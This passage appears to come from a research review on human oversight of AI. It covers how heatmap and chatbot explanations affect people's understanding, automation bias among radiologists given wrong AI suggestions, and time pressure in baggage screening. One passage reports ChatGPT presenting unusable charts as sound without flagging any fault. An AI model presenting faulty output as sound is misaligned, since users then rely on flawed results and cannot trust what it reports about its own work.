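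*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four types of visual explanation on 950 online workers, in 19 studies of 50 people each. In one study, participants saw a photo of a bird and four heatmaps, each showing the evidence for a different species. The researchers hid the species names so that nobody could use knowledge of birds. Participants chose the species they thought was correct and the one they thought the AI had chosen.

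When the AI was right, participants identified its choice 69.2% of the time and the correct species 71.2% of the time. When it was wrong, they still identified its choice 53.6% of the time, but identified the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing among four options. The heatmaps helped them somewhat to tell what the AI had chosen, but barely helped them tell whether it was wrong. In a separate study, people saw one AI output at a time with its heatmap and judged 67.2% of the wrong outputs to be correct.

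Participants also rated their own understanding three times on a five-point scale. The average was 3.7 after the instructions and 3.8 after the task. Although participants had done badly, their ratings fell only after they saw their scores, to an average of 3.5. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

The same project shows that people may answer comprehension questions about a type of explanation correctly and still be unable to use it to find the AI's errors. One type of explanation was a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the photo. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly. But when they had to judge whether the AI's predictions were right by looking for a step they disagreed with, they scored 52.8%, which they could have got by guessing.

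*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly whether people had learned the AI's rule. The 1,150 participants studied photos together with the AI's outputs, and most of them also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the AI's outputs on new photos without heatmaps. Heatmaps at this stage could have given the answer away, letting participants score well without having learned anything. The researchers divided the accuracy of people who had trained with heatmaps by that of people who had trained without them, so a score above 1 means that the heatmaps helped.

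The results depended on what there was to learn:

| Photos | What the participants had to work out | Score for six heatmap methods |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | The AI judged by the background | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Leaves | The AI used features unfamiliar to non-experts | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Everyday photos, half of them misclassified | When the AI would make a mistake | 0.90 to 1.00 |

On the husky and wolf images, people who trained with the best heatmap method predicted 84.1% of the AI's outputs correctly in the last session, compared with 62.9% for people who trained without heatmaps. None of the six methods helped on the everyday photos, which come closest to an overseer's task.

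Colin and colleagues simplified their task by using only two-way choices. Kim and colleagues trimmed the more elaborate explanations in HIVE because people in pilot tests found them overwhelming, and Colin and colleagues objected that this makes complicated methods look better than they are. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that HIVE participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and that explanations based on sample image patches were presented in a way that did not match how the AI used them. These objections bear on which explanation method is best, but they do less to explain why people chose the correct bird at the rate of chance, since that result came from simple heatmaps and a simple choice among four options.

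### When the explanation itself is partly wrong

A heatmap only approximates what produced an AI output, and with a real AI nobody knows exactly how good the approximation is. People who predict the AI badly may therefore have misread an accurate heatmap or been misled by an inaccurate one. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing both the data and the AI.

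The researchers drew random wavy lines and added one bump to each, a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The lines already had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added bump was hard to pick out by eye. There was no real AI. The "AI output" was the class of the added bump, and a heatmap marked the stretch of line that supposedly decided that output. Since the added bump alone determined the output, the researchers knew what a fully correct heatmap would mark.

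Each of the 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw heatmaps of only one of four quality levels. At the best level, the marked stretch covered the bump. At the others, the researchers had shifted it sideways so that the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted the AI's output for 20 lines, with feedback after each, then for 20 more without it. Even a perfect heatmap didn't reveal the answer, because it showed where the bump was but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

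| Overlap of heatmap and bump | Participants | Average accuracy on last 20 lines | Standard deviation | Stated the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with 70% or 55% overlap than with fully correct heatmaps. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive, because the data fit both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points. The researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more between 70% and 55% overlap, and they suggest that further errors in the heatmap make little difference below some threshold. But accuracy at 70% overlap was already within five points of the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

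With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs, while many of the others stayed near chance, a split the averages don't show. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody correctly predicted more than 15. Worse heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

People who could predict the AI's output also couldn't always state its rule. Of those 23 successful predictors, 12 could say that the AI used local peaks and valleys, nine named something else, and two reported no pattern. These 11 people may have learned a habit that worked without understanding why, or they may have had trouble describing an abstract shape. Conversely, with 85% overlap, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but only 8 of them made at least 16 correct predictions. Across all conditions, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the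 line underneath.

When the heatmaps were less accurate, perceived understanding fell much less than performance. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% agreed, although few did much better than guessing. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), but otherwise there was mostly almost no correlation. Even with fully correct heatmaps, ratings were unrelated to accuracy among the 28 people who scored below 80%. These were exploratory comparisons of small groups, but if they hold up, questionnaires are least useful for identifying people who have misunderstood.

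Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor one is worse than none. The invented AI was also never wrong, so a heatmap that was faithful to it also pointed to the right evidence for the task. If an AI recognised wolves by the snow, a faithful heatmap would highlight the snow instead of the wolf.

### When an AI explains the explanation

Many people find heatmaps hard to interpret, and developers have begun to add a language model that explains them in words. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 60 people who had not done research on explainable AI. Participants saw photos on which three image classifiers gave the same answer, along with an explanation of each classifier's answer, and had to choose the classifier that would do best on new photos. The classifiers were right on 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% of a standard test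 set.

A third of the participants then discussed the explanations with a chatbot that the researchers had trained for the purpose, a third discussed them with the general-purpose model it was built from, and the rest reread the material for 15 minutes. Afterwards everyone repeated the test. Averaged over the four explanation methods in the study, the results were:

| Group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Self-rated understanding before (out of 7) | Self-rated understanding after |
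|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45% | 47% | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| General chatbot | 46% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.70 |
| Specialised chatbot | 46% | 67% | 3.90 | 5.20 |

In this study, people's ratings of their own understanding rose along with their correct choices, but not in proportion. The general chatbot raised ratings about 60% as much as the specialised one did, but raised correct choices less than 40% as much. Before any conversation, ratings were also poorly matched to correct choices. The 15 people who saw explanations from a method called LIME chose correctly 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and rated their understanding at 4.3. The 15 who saw heatmaps from another method, Grad-CAM, chose correctly 79% of the time but rated their understanding slightly lower, at 4.0.

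These figures are rough because there were only five people for each combination of method and group. The researchers had also picked photos on which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible-looking explanations, so participants could succeed by preferring explanations that marked distinctive parts of the object. This is a fair test of whether people can read an explanation that contains useful information, but it does not show that they could choose well among real products, whose explanations may contain none.

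*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) measured only participants' ratings. The 128 participants saw seven graphics explaining AI predictions, with and without an accompanying text about each graphic written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. One graphic was a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, and the other six concerned text or tables of data. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings rose most among people who seldom used explanation tools.

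The researchers acknowledge that the text may have improved people's understanding or created an "illusion" of it, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses. Some details of the experiment make an illusion hard to dismiss. The text about the circuit board ended by reporting that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't help anyone interpret this particular heatmap. Participants also spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. Either the text saved them time puzzling over the graphics or they skimmed it.

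A conversational AI may produce the chart itself. In 60 sessions, Lee and colleagues watched 20 people with no training in data visualisation use ChatGPT to make and interpret charts about films or cars. The researchers judged 42 of the 178 charts unusable or barely usable, and ChatGPT presented none of these as faulty. Participants tried to check the data or the method only three times. They still rated their confidence in the results at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93.

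Participants wrote down 11 factually wrong conclusions, roughly 5% of the total, given that they recorded three to five per session. The study had no comparison group working without AI. Participants had copied none of the 11 from ChatGPT, and ten came from cluttered or badly designed charts, so these were mostly people's own misreadings of poor charts. Two participants got nearly identical charts of film budgets and takings that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures in one and added them up in the other. Someone who doesn't know which calculation ChatGPT used can read such a chart accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about the film industry.

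### How reliance and understanding come apart

People who understand an image sometimes follow a wrong AI output, and people who misread it sometimes reject a right one. All four combinations have measured examples if understanding means reading the case correctly without help from the AI:

| | Followed the AI | Did not follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Read the case correctly** | Trainee radiologists put breast images in the right category but changed the patient's management to fit a wrong AI risk estimate in 19.4% of cases | In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people whose first answer was right kept it in 80% of cases when the AI was wrong |
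| **Misread the case** | In the same ten datasets, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer in 34% of cases | In the other 66%, they did not adopt the AI's right answer |

The rows only roughly separate people who understood from people who did not, because the ten datasets include some tasks without images and a right answer to a yes/no question can be a lucky guess. The people in the lower left cell misread the case but reached the right answer by following advice. The novices who used ChatGPT probably belong in that cell too, with worse results. Twelve of the 20 copied its suggestions at least once, and three adopted inappropriate ones, but Lee and colleagues did not calculate how often participants' conclusions followed the AI.

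None of the studies in this section measured forward simulation and reliance in the same people, so the same table for understanding of the AI's rule would be empty. The participants who studied wavy lines had no decision of their own to make, and those who learned to predict the wolf classifier never had to accept or reject its answers. It is therefore unknown whether the 12 people who could both predict the invented AI and state its rule would have been better than the others at deciding when to follow it.

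### Whether predicting the AI is enough to oversee it

*CoAX* (2026), which models how people reason from explanations, treats understanding an AI's predictions as a prerequisite for working well with the AI. Baer and colleagues call the ability to predict an AI's decisions a minimal requirement. They argue that if an explanation cannot help people do this in a simple, controlled task, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

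Being able to predict an AI's answers is not enough to oversee it. In the HIVE bird study, people identified which wrong species the AI had chosen more than half the time, but they found the correct species no more often than by guessing. An overseer like this can often predict the AI's answer but has no grounds for overruling it.

A high forward simulation score may not reflect knowledge of the AI. In the invented set of 100 images used earlier to compare measures of reliance, the AI was right on 80 and the person on 70, and they gave the same answer on 62. If that person knew nothing about the AI and predicted that it would always agree with them, they would score 62%. Someone who read every image correctly and always predicted that the AI would give the correct answer would score 80% without predicting any of its 20 errors.

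Researchers can prevent this by including more images that the AI gets wrong, or by reporting forward simulation scores separately for those images, where the perfect reader in the example would score zero. In Colin and colleagues' set of everyday photos, the AI misclassified half, so someone who always predicted that it would give the correct answer would score only 50%. Heatmaps gave no benefit on these photos.

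People also don't always need to predict the AI's output. A radiologist who reads a film correctly before looking at the AI output can catch even an unexpected error by comparing the two. Knowledge of the AI becomes more valuable when people can't check everything themselves, because there are too many films or the signs are too faint. Someone who knows that the software misses nodules behind the heart can spend the available time checking there. This takes a much narrower skill than forward simulation, since the reader only has to recognise the kinds of film on which the AI tends to be wrong, not predict its output on ordinary films.

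## How expert readers respond to wrong AI findings

Radiologists often follow wrong AI outputs even without time pressure. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Its categories run from normal to highly suspicious, and each comes with a recommendation, such as routine screening or a biopsy. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each mammogram. They believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

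| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

### What the mammography figures compare

The last two columns describe different mammograms, some with right suggestions and some with wrong ones. Nobody read the images without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The right suggestions probably raised the figures of about 80% above the radiologists' ordinary accuracy. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest.

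In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) found that radiology residents (doctors in training) working without AI matched the BI-RADS category chosen by two experts in only 46.6% of readings. If Dratsch's inexperienced readers would have done about as well alone, correct AI suggestions raised their accuracy by 33 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 27. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different images, but it suggests that wrong suggestions may account for only about half of the 60-point gap.

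Every group of radiologists rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying them. The suggestions were correct for 70% of the last 40 mammograms. Based on the averages in the table, the inexperienced group was correct 62% of the time, the moderately experienced group 64% and the very experienced group 71%. Only the very experienced group did as well as it would have done by accepting every suggestion.

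The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a good reason to trust the system. A system that is right 70% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time, so the opening run was evidence of a much better system than the one they went on to use. Inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10. Some of the reliance the experiment measured was therefore a sensible response to a misleading track record, and readers who had seen a few early mistakes might have resisted the wrong suggestions more.

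Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use. The error rate affects estimates of harm. A gap of 60 percentage points means about 18 fewer correct ratings per 100 mammograms if 30 of the suggestions are wrong, but about one fewer if 2 are wrong. The gap itself could also differ in practice, where errors are rarer and readers may be less alert to them.

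An AI that badly misleads readers when it is wrong can still help overall. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure of two readings per mammogram.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a study in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan measured more directly how often readers adopt a wrong suggestion. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers moved 30% of a real AI's suggestions by one category. When the altered suggestion was on the screen from the start, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they rated the mammogram before seeing the suggestion, they changed a correct rating to match the altered suggestion in 61 of 180 (34%). These rates are much lower than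 the share of wrong ratings in Dratsch's experiment, partly because that experiment counted every wrong rating, whether or not it matched the suggestion.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included the unaided comparison that Dratsch's experiment lacked. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with a commercial program that marks suspicious regions and scores each one out of 100. The researchers had deliberately included cases the program got wrong, 14 cancers it missed and 14 healthy cases it falsely marked, so errors were much more common than in normal screening.

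On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (10 cancers) to 39% with it (5 or 6). These were errors of omission by specialists who had mostly been able to see the same cancers six weeks earlier.

Readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI on the 14 healthy cases it had falsely marked, although people usually fear that false marks will cause more false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows one of these cases, with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman for more tests without the AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them.

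Another possible explanation is that readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session, whatever the AI showed, which would also make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Since the session with AI always came second, only a repeat session without AI could rule this out. Taib and colleagues concluded that vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They added that this should not mean more marks, because median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. The two aims conflict if vendors can reduce misses only by marking fainter signs.

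False AI marks misled some readers in the brain scan study by Kim and colleagues. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Three were residents with a year or less of experience in brain imaging, three were certified general radiologists, and three were certified neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain. To build trust, the researchers first showed them five examples in which the AI was right. When reading with AI, the radiologists had to look at its marks before the plain images. They rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm).

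Each group of three made 30 ratings of places that the AI had falsely marked:

| Readers | "Certainly no aneurysm", without AI | "Certainly no aneurysm", with AI | Follow-up MRI advised, without AI | Follow-up MRI advised, with AI | Average time per scan, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 | 21 | 228 s, 164 s |
| General radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 | 9 | 157 s, 126 s |
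| Neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 | 6 | 154 s, 118 s |

Only the residents changed their ratings and advice by more than chance could easily explain. They more than doubled their requests for a follow-up MRI, but they did not request catheter angiography, the invasive test, more often. The order of the sessions can't explain the result here, because the radiologists read half of the scans with AI and half without in each session.

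The AI also helped the residents find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few scans that drop could be chance. Taking the AI's marks seriously led residents to both the extra aneurysms and the needless scans.

In ordinary use, needless scans would outnumber the extra aneurysms found. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have an aneurysm, and cite a typical sensitivity of 91.2% and specificity of 83.5% for such software. At those rates, the software would wrongly flag about 16 of every 100 patients and correctly flag fewer than two, so only about one in ten flagged patients would have an aneurysm.

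All three groups read about a quarter faster on average with AI, although half the scans contained a false mark. Many readers assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have left unmarked. The experiment did not test whether they should have worried more, because it did not measure how readers responded to aneurysms the software missed. The British screening readers' results suggest that this is worth testing.

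### How an AI output changes the reading

An AI output can change where people look, how much evidence they need before they call something abnormal, and how sure they feel. Each of these effects shows up in different parts of the data.

Eye tracking gives the clearest evidence that a box attracts the gaze. Matsumoto and colleagues compared three radiologists' eye movements with and without boxes on the 96 chest X-rays where a box correctly marked a nodule. With the box, all three looked at the nodule sooner, by an average of 1.3 seconds, and they looked at it for an average of 1.3 seconds longer. Practice can't explain this result, because they read the films with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so practice should have made them faster without the boxes.

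The effect on the rest of the film is less certain. With boxes, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer per film and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lung area. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding fast and verifying thoroughly. But the readers were also seeing the films for the first time, which alone could have made them slower and more careful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), by Gommers and colleagues, examined the same question with 150 mammography examinations. Radiologists with AI support in that study, by contrast, spent less time on the rest of the breast and more on the areas the AI flagged, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Matsumoto's study had only three readers, so it can't settle whether chest X-rays differ from mammograms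 in this respect.

In the brain scan study, most of the ratings that rose with AI had been "certainly no aneurysm" without it. The AI's marks seem to have made readers reconsider places they had thought clear or had hardly noticed. Readers still had to decide whether a loop in an artery was an aneurysm. The ratings do not separate the effect of looking again from the effect of knowing that the AI had marked the spot.

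In Bernstein's chest X-ray study, false "Abnormal" labels led radiologists to request many more needless CT scans, even when no box showed them where to look. The labels most likely lowered the amount of evidence the radiologists required, although they may also have made the radiologists search longer until they found something worrying.

The residents in the study by Cîrlig and colleagues also changed their ratings in the direction of the AI output. Ten residents rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they saw the images again, with their earlier ratings and the output of a commercial program, and could revise those ratings. They changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings. When the program found nothing, 67 of the 79 changes were to a less suspicious category. When it reported high suspicion, 63 of the 66 changes were to a more suspicious one.

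The residents made the 67 downgrades where the program had found nothing, so there were no marks to draw their attention, and the downgrades look like a change in threshold. However, ratings on breasts where a program finds nothing are the most likely to have been too high, and the residents might have lowered some of them on a second look even without AI. Cîrlig and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects because no group reread the images without AI.

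In another 325 readings, the residents kept the category and changed only how confident they were. Whenever they changed anything, they had to choose one of three reasons:

| Reason | Category changed (216 readings) | Only confidence changed (325 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI highlighted a finding they had overlooked | 79 (37%) | 18 (6%) |
| They trusted the AI over their first judgement | 70 (32%) | 271 (83%) |
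| Other or unclear | 67 (31%) | 36 (11%) |

By the residents' own account, the AI had therefore improved their search in more than a third of the category changes. The answers about confidence are harder to interpret because the list did not include "the AI agreed with me". Residents who kept the same category had not really put the AI above their own judgement, so many of the 271 probably chose the closest available option to say that the AI had reassured them.

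Confidence rose much more than accuracy. The share of readings with a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with the experts went from 46.6% to 47.6%, a change small enough to be chance. The residents did improve on the distinction that matters most for patients, which is whether a breast is suspicious (category 4 or 5). They gave a suspicious rating to 82.3% of the breasts that the experts had rated suspicious, up from 72.0%, without raising more false alarms. Of the 216 changes of category, 131 moved closer to the experts' rating and 80 moved further away.

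Residents were most likely to change their minds when they had been unsure. They revised the category in 27.0% of readings they had given a confidence score of 2 but only 3.6% of those they had scored 5. If agreement with an AI raises confidence, it may make a reader less willing to reconsider later, including when the AI and the reader have made the same mistake. The study did not follow the residents long enough to test this, and it planted no errors, so it can't show how often a wrong output made them more confident.

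It is also unclear whether the British screening readers missed the unmarked cancers because they did not look at them or because they looked and dismissed them. On those cases they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of 6%, while their sensitivity fell by almost half. This suggests their decisions changed more than the way they looked at the images, but the fixation rate does not show whether they looked at the cancer.

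### What experience protects against

Experience protects best against false alarms. In Dratsch's experiment, the researchers scored how strongly readers leaned towards wrong suggestions that were too high. The average score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. In the brain scan study, the three neuroradiologists were as sure with the AI as without it that the falsely marked arteries were healthy. Five of the ten false findings in that study were loops in a vessel, which someone who has seen thousands of scans can recognise quickly once the AI marks them.

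Greater scepticism alone would not explain this pattern, because Dratsch's very experienced radiologists also accepted slightly more of the correct suggestions than inexperienced ones did.

Experience gives less protection when the AI misses something, because there is no mark to check and the expert has to search as thoroughly as they would without the software. Half of the British screening readers had at least 14 years' experience, yet the group's sensitivity still fell by 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI had missed. That study had no inexperienced group, so novices' sensitivity might have fallen further.

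Experts were still susceptible to wrong AI suggestions that they could check. In Dratsch's study, very experienced readers gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In Milan, the most experienced pair of radiologists followed 30.0% of the wrong suggestions shown from the start, compared with 41.7% for the least experienced pair. Each group had only two people, so the difference may be due as much to the individuals as to their experience.

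The kind of experience seems to matter as well. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) reports that Dratsch's moderately experienced group averaged 5.4 years of experience and the inexperienced group 2.8. Yet the groups differed by only eight months in mammography experience and five percentage points in accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. Extra years in other areas of radiology may do little to help readers resist a wrong suggestion about a breast image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents who had completed a dedicated breast rotation chose the right management about 90% of the time whether the AI was right or wrong. More junior residents did so 77.3% of the time when it was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The residents worked from written descriptions, so the study did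 not test whether they could see the findings for themselves.

Individual readers can also depart from the general pattern. If Matsumoto and colleagues list their readers in the order they describe them, the reader most misled by wrong and missing boxes had five years' experience, and the reader with one year was affected little. The most misled reader was also the fastest, typically spending about 5 seconds on a film with a correct box, while the other two spent 13 seconds or more.

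Even skilled image readers can have reasons to follow an AI finding they doubt. Two radiologists in the brain scan study said they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm, because they might face legal consequences for ignoring it. Another reader said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI finding, so a radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. The neuroradiologists did not order more scans in the experiment, but they faced no risk of a lawsuit from a patient there.

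## Time limits in visual search and baggage screening

A radiologist who doubts an AI finding can look at the image again, but an airport screener with a queue of passengers waiting may not have time. Psychologists have tested deadlines mostly with baggage X-rays and similar search tasks, in which a person looks for a target that may not be there. Under time pressure, people followed the AI more in some experiments, about as much in others, and less in one.

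### Searching against the clock

In a common model of visual search, people inspect one place after another and stop when they find the target. Suppose a bag has 20 places to check and each takes half a second. Finding a weapon takes about 5 seconds on average, but clearing a safe bag takes the full 10. A screener with a 5-second limit can check only half the places before clearing a bag, and misses about half the weapons if they are equally likely to be anywhere.

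In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much people searched by having them search with a computer mouse. Forty-five people with no screening experience looked for a gun or a knife in 240 baggage X-rays, half of which contained one. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. To see it again, people moved a window that revealed about 6% of the image at a time. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. On half the bags, a simulated aid that was right 85% of the time gave a green signal for "no threat" or a red one for "threat", without showing where the weapon was.

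People given 10 seconds per bag took an average of about 6.5 seconds to clear a safe bag correctly and about 3.1 seconds to find a weapon. People given 5 seconds took about 4.0 and 2.4 seconds. The 5-second group moved the window faster, uncovering 14.7% of the screen per second compared with 11.3%, but this did not make up for the lost time. On safe bags, they stopped after seeing less of the image. On bags with a weapon, they uncovered about as much as the 10-second group but had less time to recognise what they saw.

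Accuracy was 90.4% in the unhurried group and 83.7% in the hurried one. Most of the difference came from missed weapons. The share of weapons found was 9.4 percentage points lower in the hurried group, and the share of safe bags wrongly flagged was 4.0 points higher. Some of the extra misses occurred because the experiment counted a bag as cleared if time ran out.

Hurried people also did better where they had learned to expect a weapon. The researchers put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. The hurried group found weapons there 4.8 points more often than elsewhere, while location made no difference to the unhurried group's accuracy.

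An AI output is more useful to someone who can't finish the search. In every 60 bags, the aid gave a red signal on 37, of which 29 held a weapon and 8 did not. Someone who searches one of these 37 bags completely, misses nothing and finds no weapon can ignore the signal. Someone who has time to search only half of each bag will find about half of the 29 weapons. Of the bags where they find nothing, 14 or 15 hold a weapon and 8 are safe, so a bag that looks safe halfway through probably holds a weapon. The best answer is then to agree with the aid, which takes no further searching.

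### When hurried people gain by following the aid

By this reasoning, hurried people should follow a good aid more often, and Stephen Rice and colleagues found that they did in a series of experiments that began with *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid, and varied the time available and the aid's reliability. Hurried people depended on the aid more, which improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

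*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes a related experiment by Rice and Keller in which the benefit of time pressure was especially clear. People with enough time tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable aid. They used the extra time to reason their way out of correct answers, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to accept the recommendations, and they equalled or outperformed the aid.

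Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might therefore correct people's tendency to rely too little on very reliable systems. This would be risky when a person's job is to catch the system's mistakes, because someone who matches the aid's accuracy by accepting all its answers catches none of its errors. In the hypothetical set of 100 images, the hurried person's accuracy rose, but they caught half as many of the aid's errors. In Rice and colleagues' own results, hurried people also relied more on the less reliable aid, and they performed worse as a result.

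Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy. People can find easy targets quickly on their own, so even a good aid doesn't help them much.

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) found a similar pattern among 122 professional airport security screeners in a simulated X-ray screening task with software that detects explosives. The software brought only small benefits where screeners did well without it. Where they did worse, they were also less confident, and software that was good at telling bombs from harmless objects helped them a great deal. A deadline that makes a search harder might have the same effect as a harder image, but this study did not test deadlines.

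### Deadlines that brought no gain

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two experiments in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each baggage X-ray. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with a less reliable one. Rieger and Manzey did not find that the shorter limit improved performance.

In the experiment where advice came before the X-ray, the shorter time limit reduced performance with or without an aid. In the experiment where advice came after people had inspected the X-ray, the shorter limit reduced performance for people working alone but not for those with either aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

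The mouse experiment produced no evidence that hurried people depended more on the aid. People were 86.3% accurate with the aid and 88.3% accurate without it, and the deadline did not significantly change this difference. They found about 90% of the weapons either way, but correctly cleared about 83% of the safe bags with the aid and 87% without it. The aid raised many false alarms, and participants accepted some of them.

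Rieger and colleagues offer several reasons why their result differs from Rice's. Rice's experiments used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The Berlin aid was only moderately reliable, the weapons were fairly easy to see, and people did better without help, so it was sensible to rely on the aid less.

This last reason applies better to the unhurried group. On a measure of sensitivity like the *d′* described earlier, the aid alone scored 2.59, the unhurried group 2.81 and the hurried group 1.96. The hurried group could therefore have learned something from the aid, particularly from its green signals, which were right on 22 of 23 bags, compared with 29 of 37 for red signals.

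The results may also understate how much the hurried group relied on the aid. The researchers excluded three people from that group who, in the second half of the experiment, either gave no answers or answered without uncovering any of the image. If any of them were copying the aid, the analysis left out the people who relied on it most.

The clearest evidence that people cut their search short comes from *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2022), in which Rieger and Manzey asked people to find target letters in a simulated medical image. Participants again uncovered the image with a mouse, and some had a highly reliable aid. One experiment varied the time pressure from image to image, and the other varied it between blocks of images.

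In both experiments, time pressure made people working without the aid less sensitive but did not harm those who had it. People searched less when they were hurried, and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that participants followed the aid's recommendations without thoroughly checking them.

Yet the person and the aid together were always less sensitive than the aid alone, with or without time pressure. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have matched the aid, so participants must have overruled it some of the time, and on balance they were wrong to do so. Searching less doesn't necessarily mean agreeing more, because a person can also reject an output after a quick look. Searching less while still overruling the aid is especially bad for oversight, because participants were giving up the evidence they needed to decide when the aid was wrong.

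### Time to look and time to reconsider

A deadline can shorten the time people have to study an image or the time they have to think about the AI's answer. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied these two periods separately. Participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks. They gave their own answer within a set time, then saw the AI's suggestion and had a further period to give a final answer.

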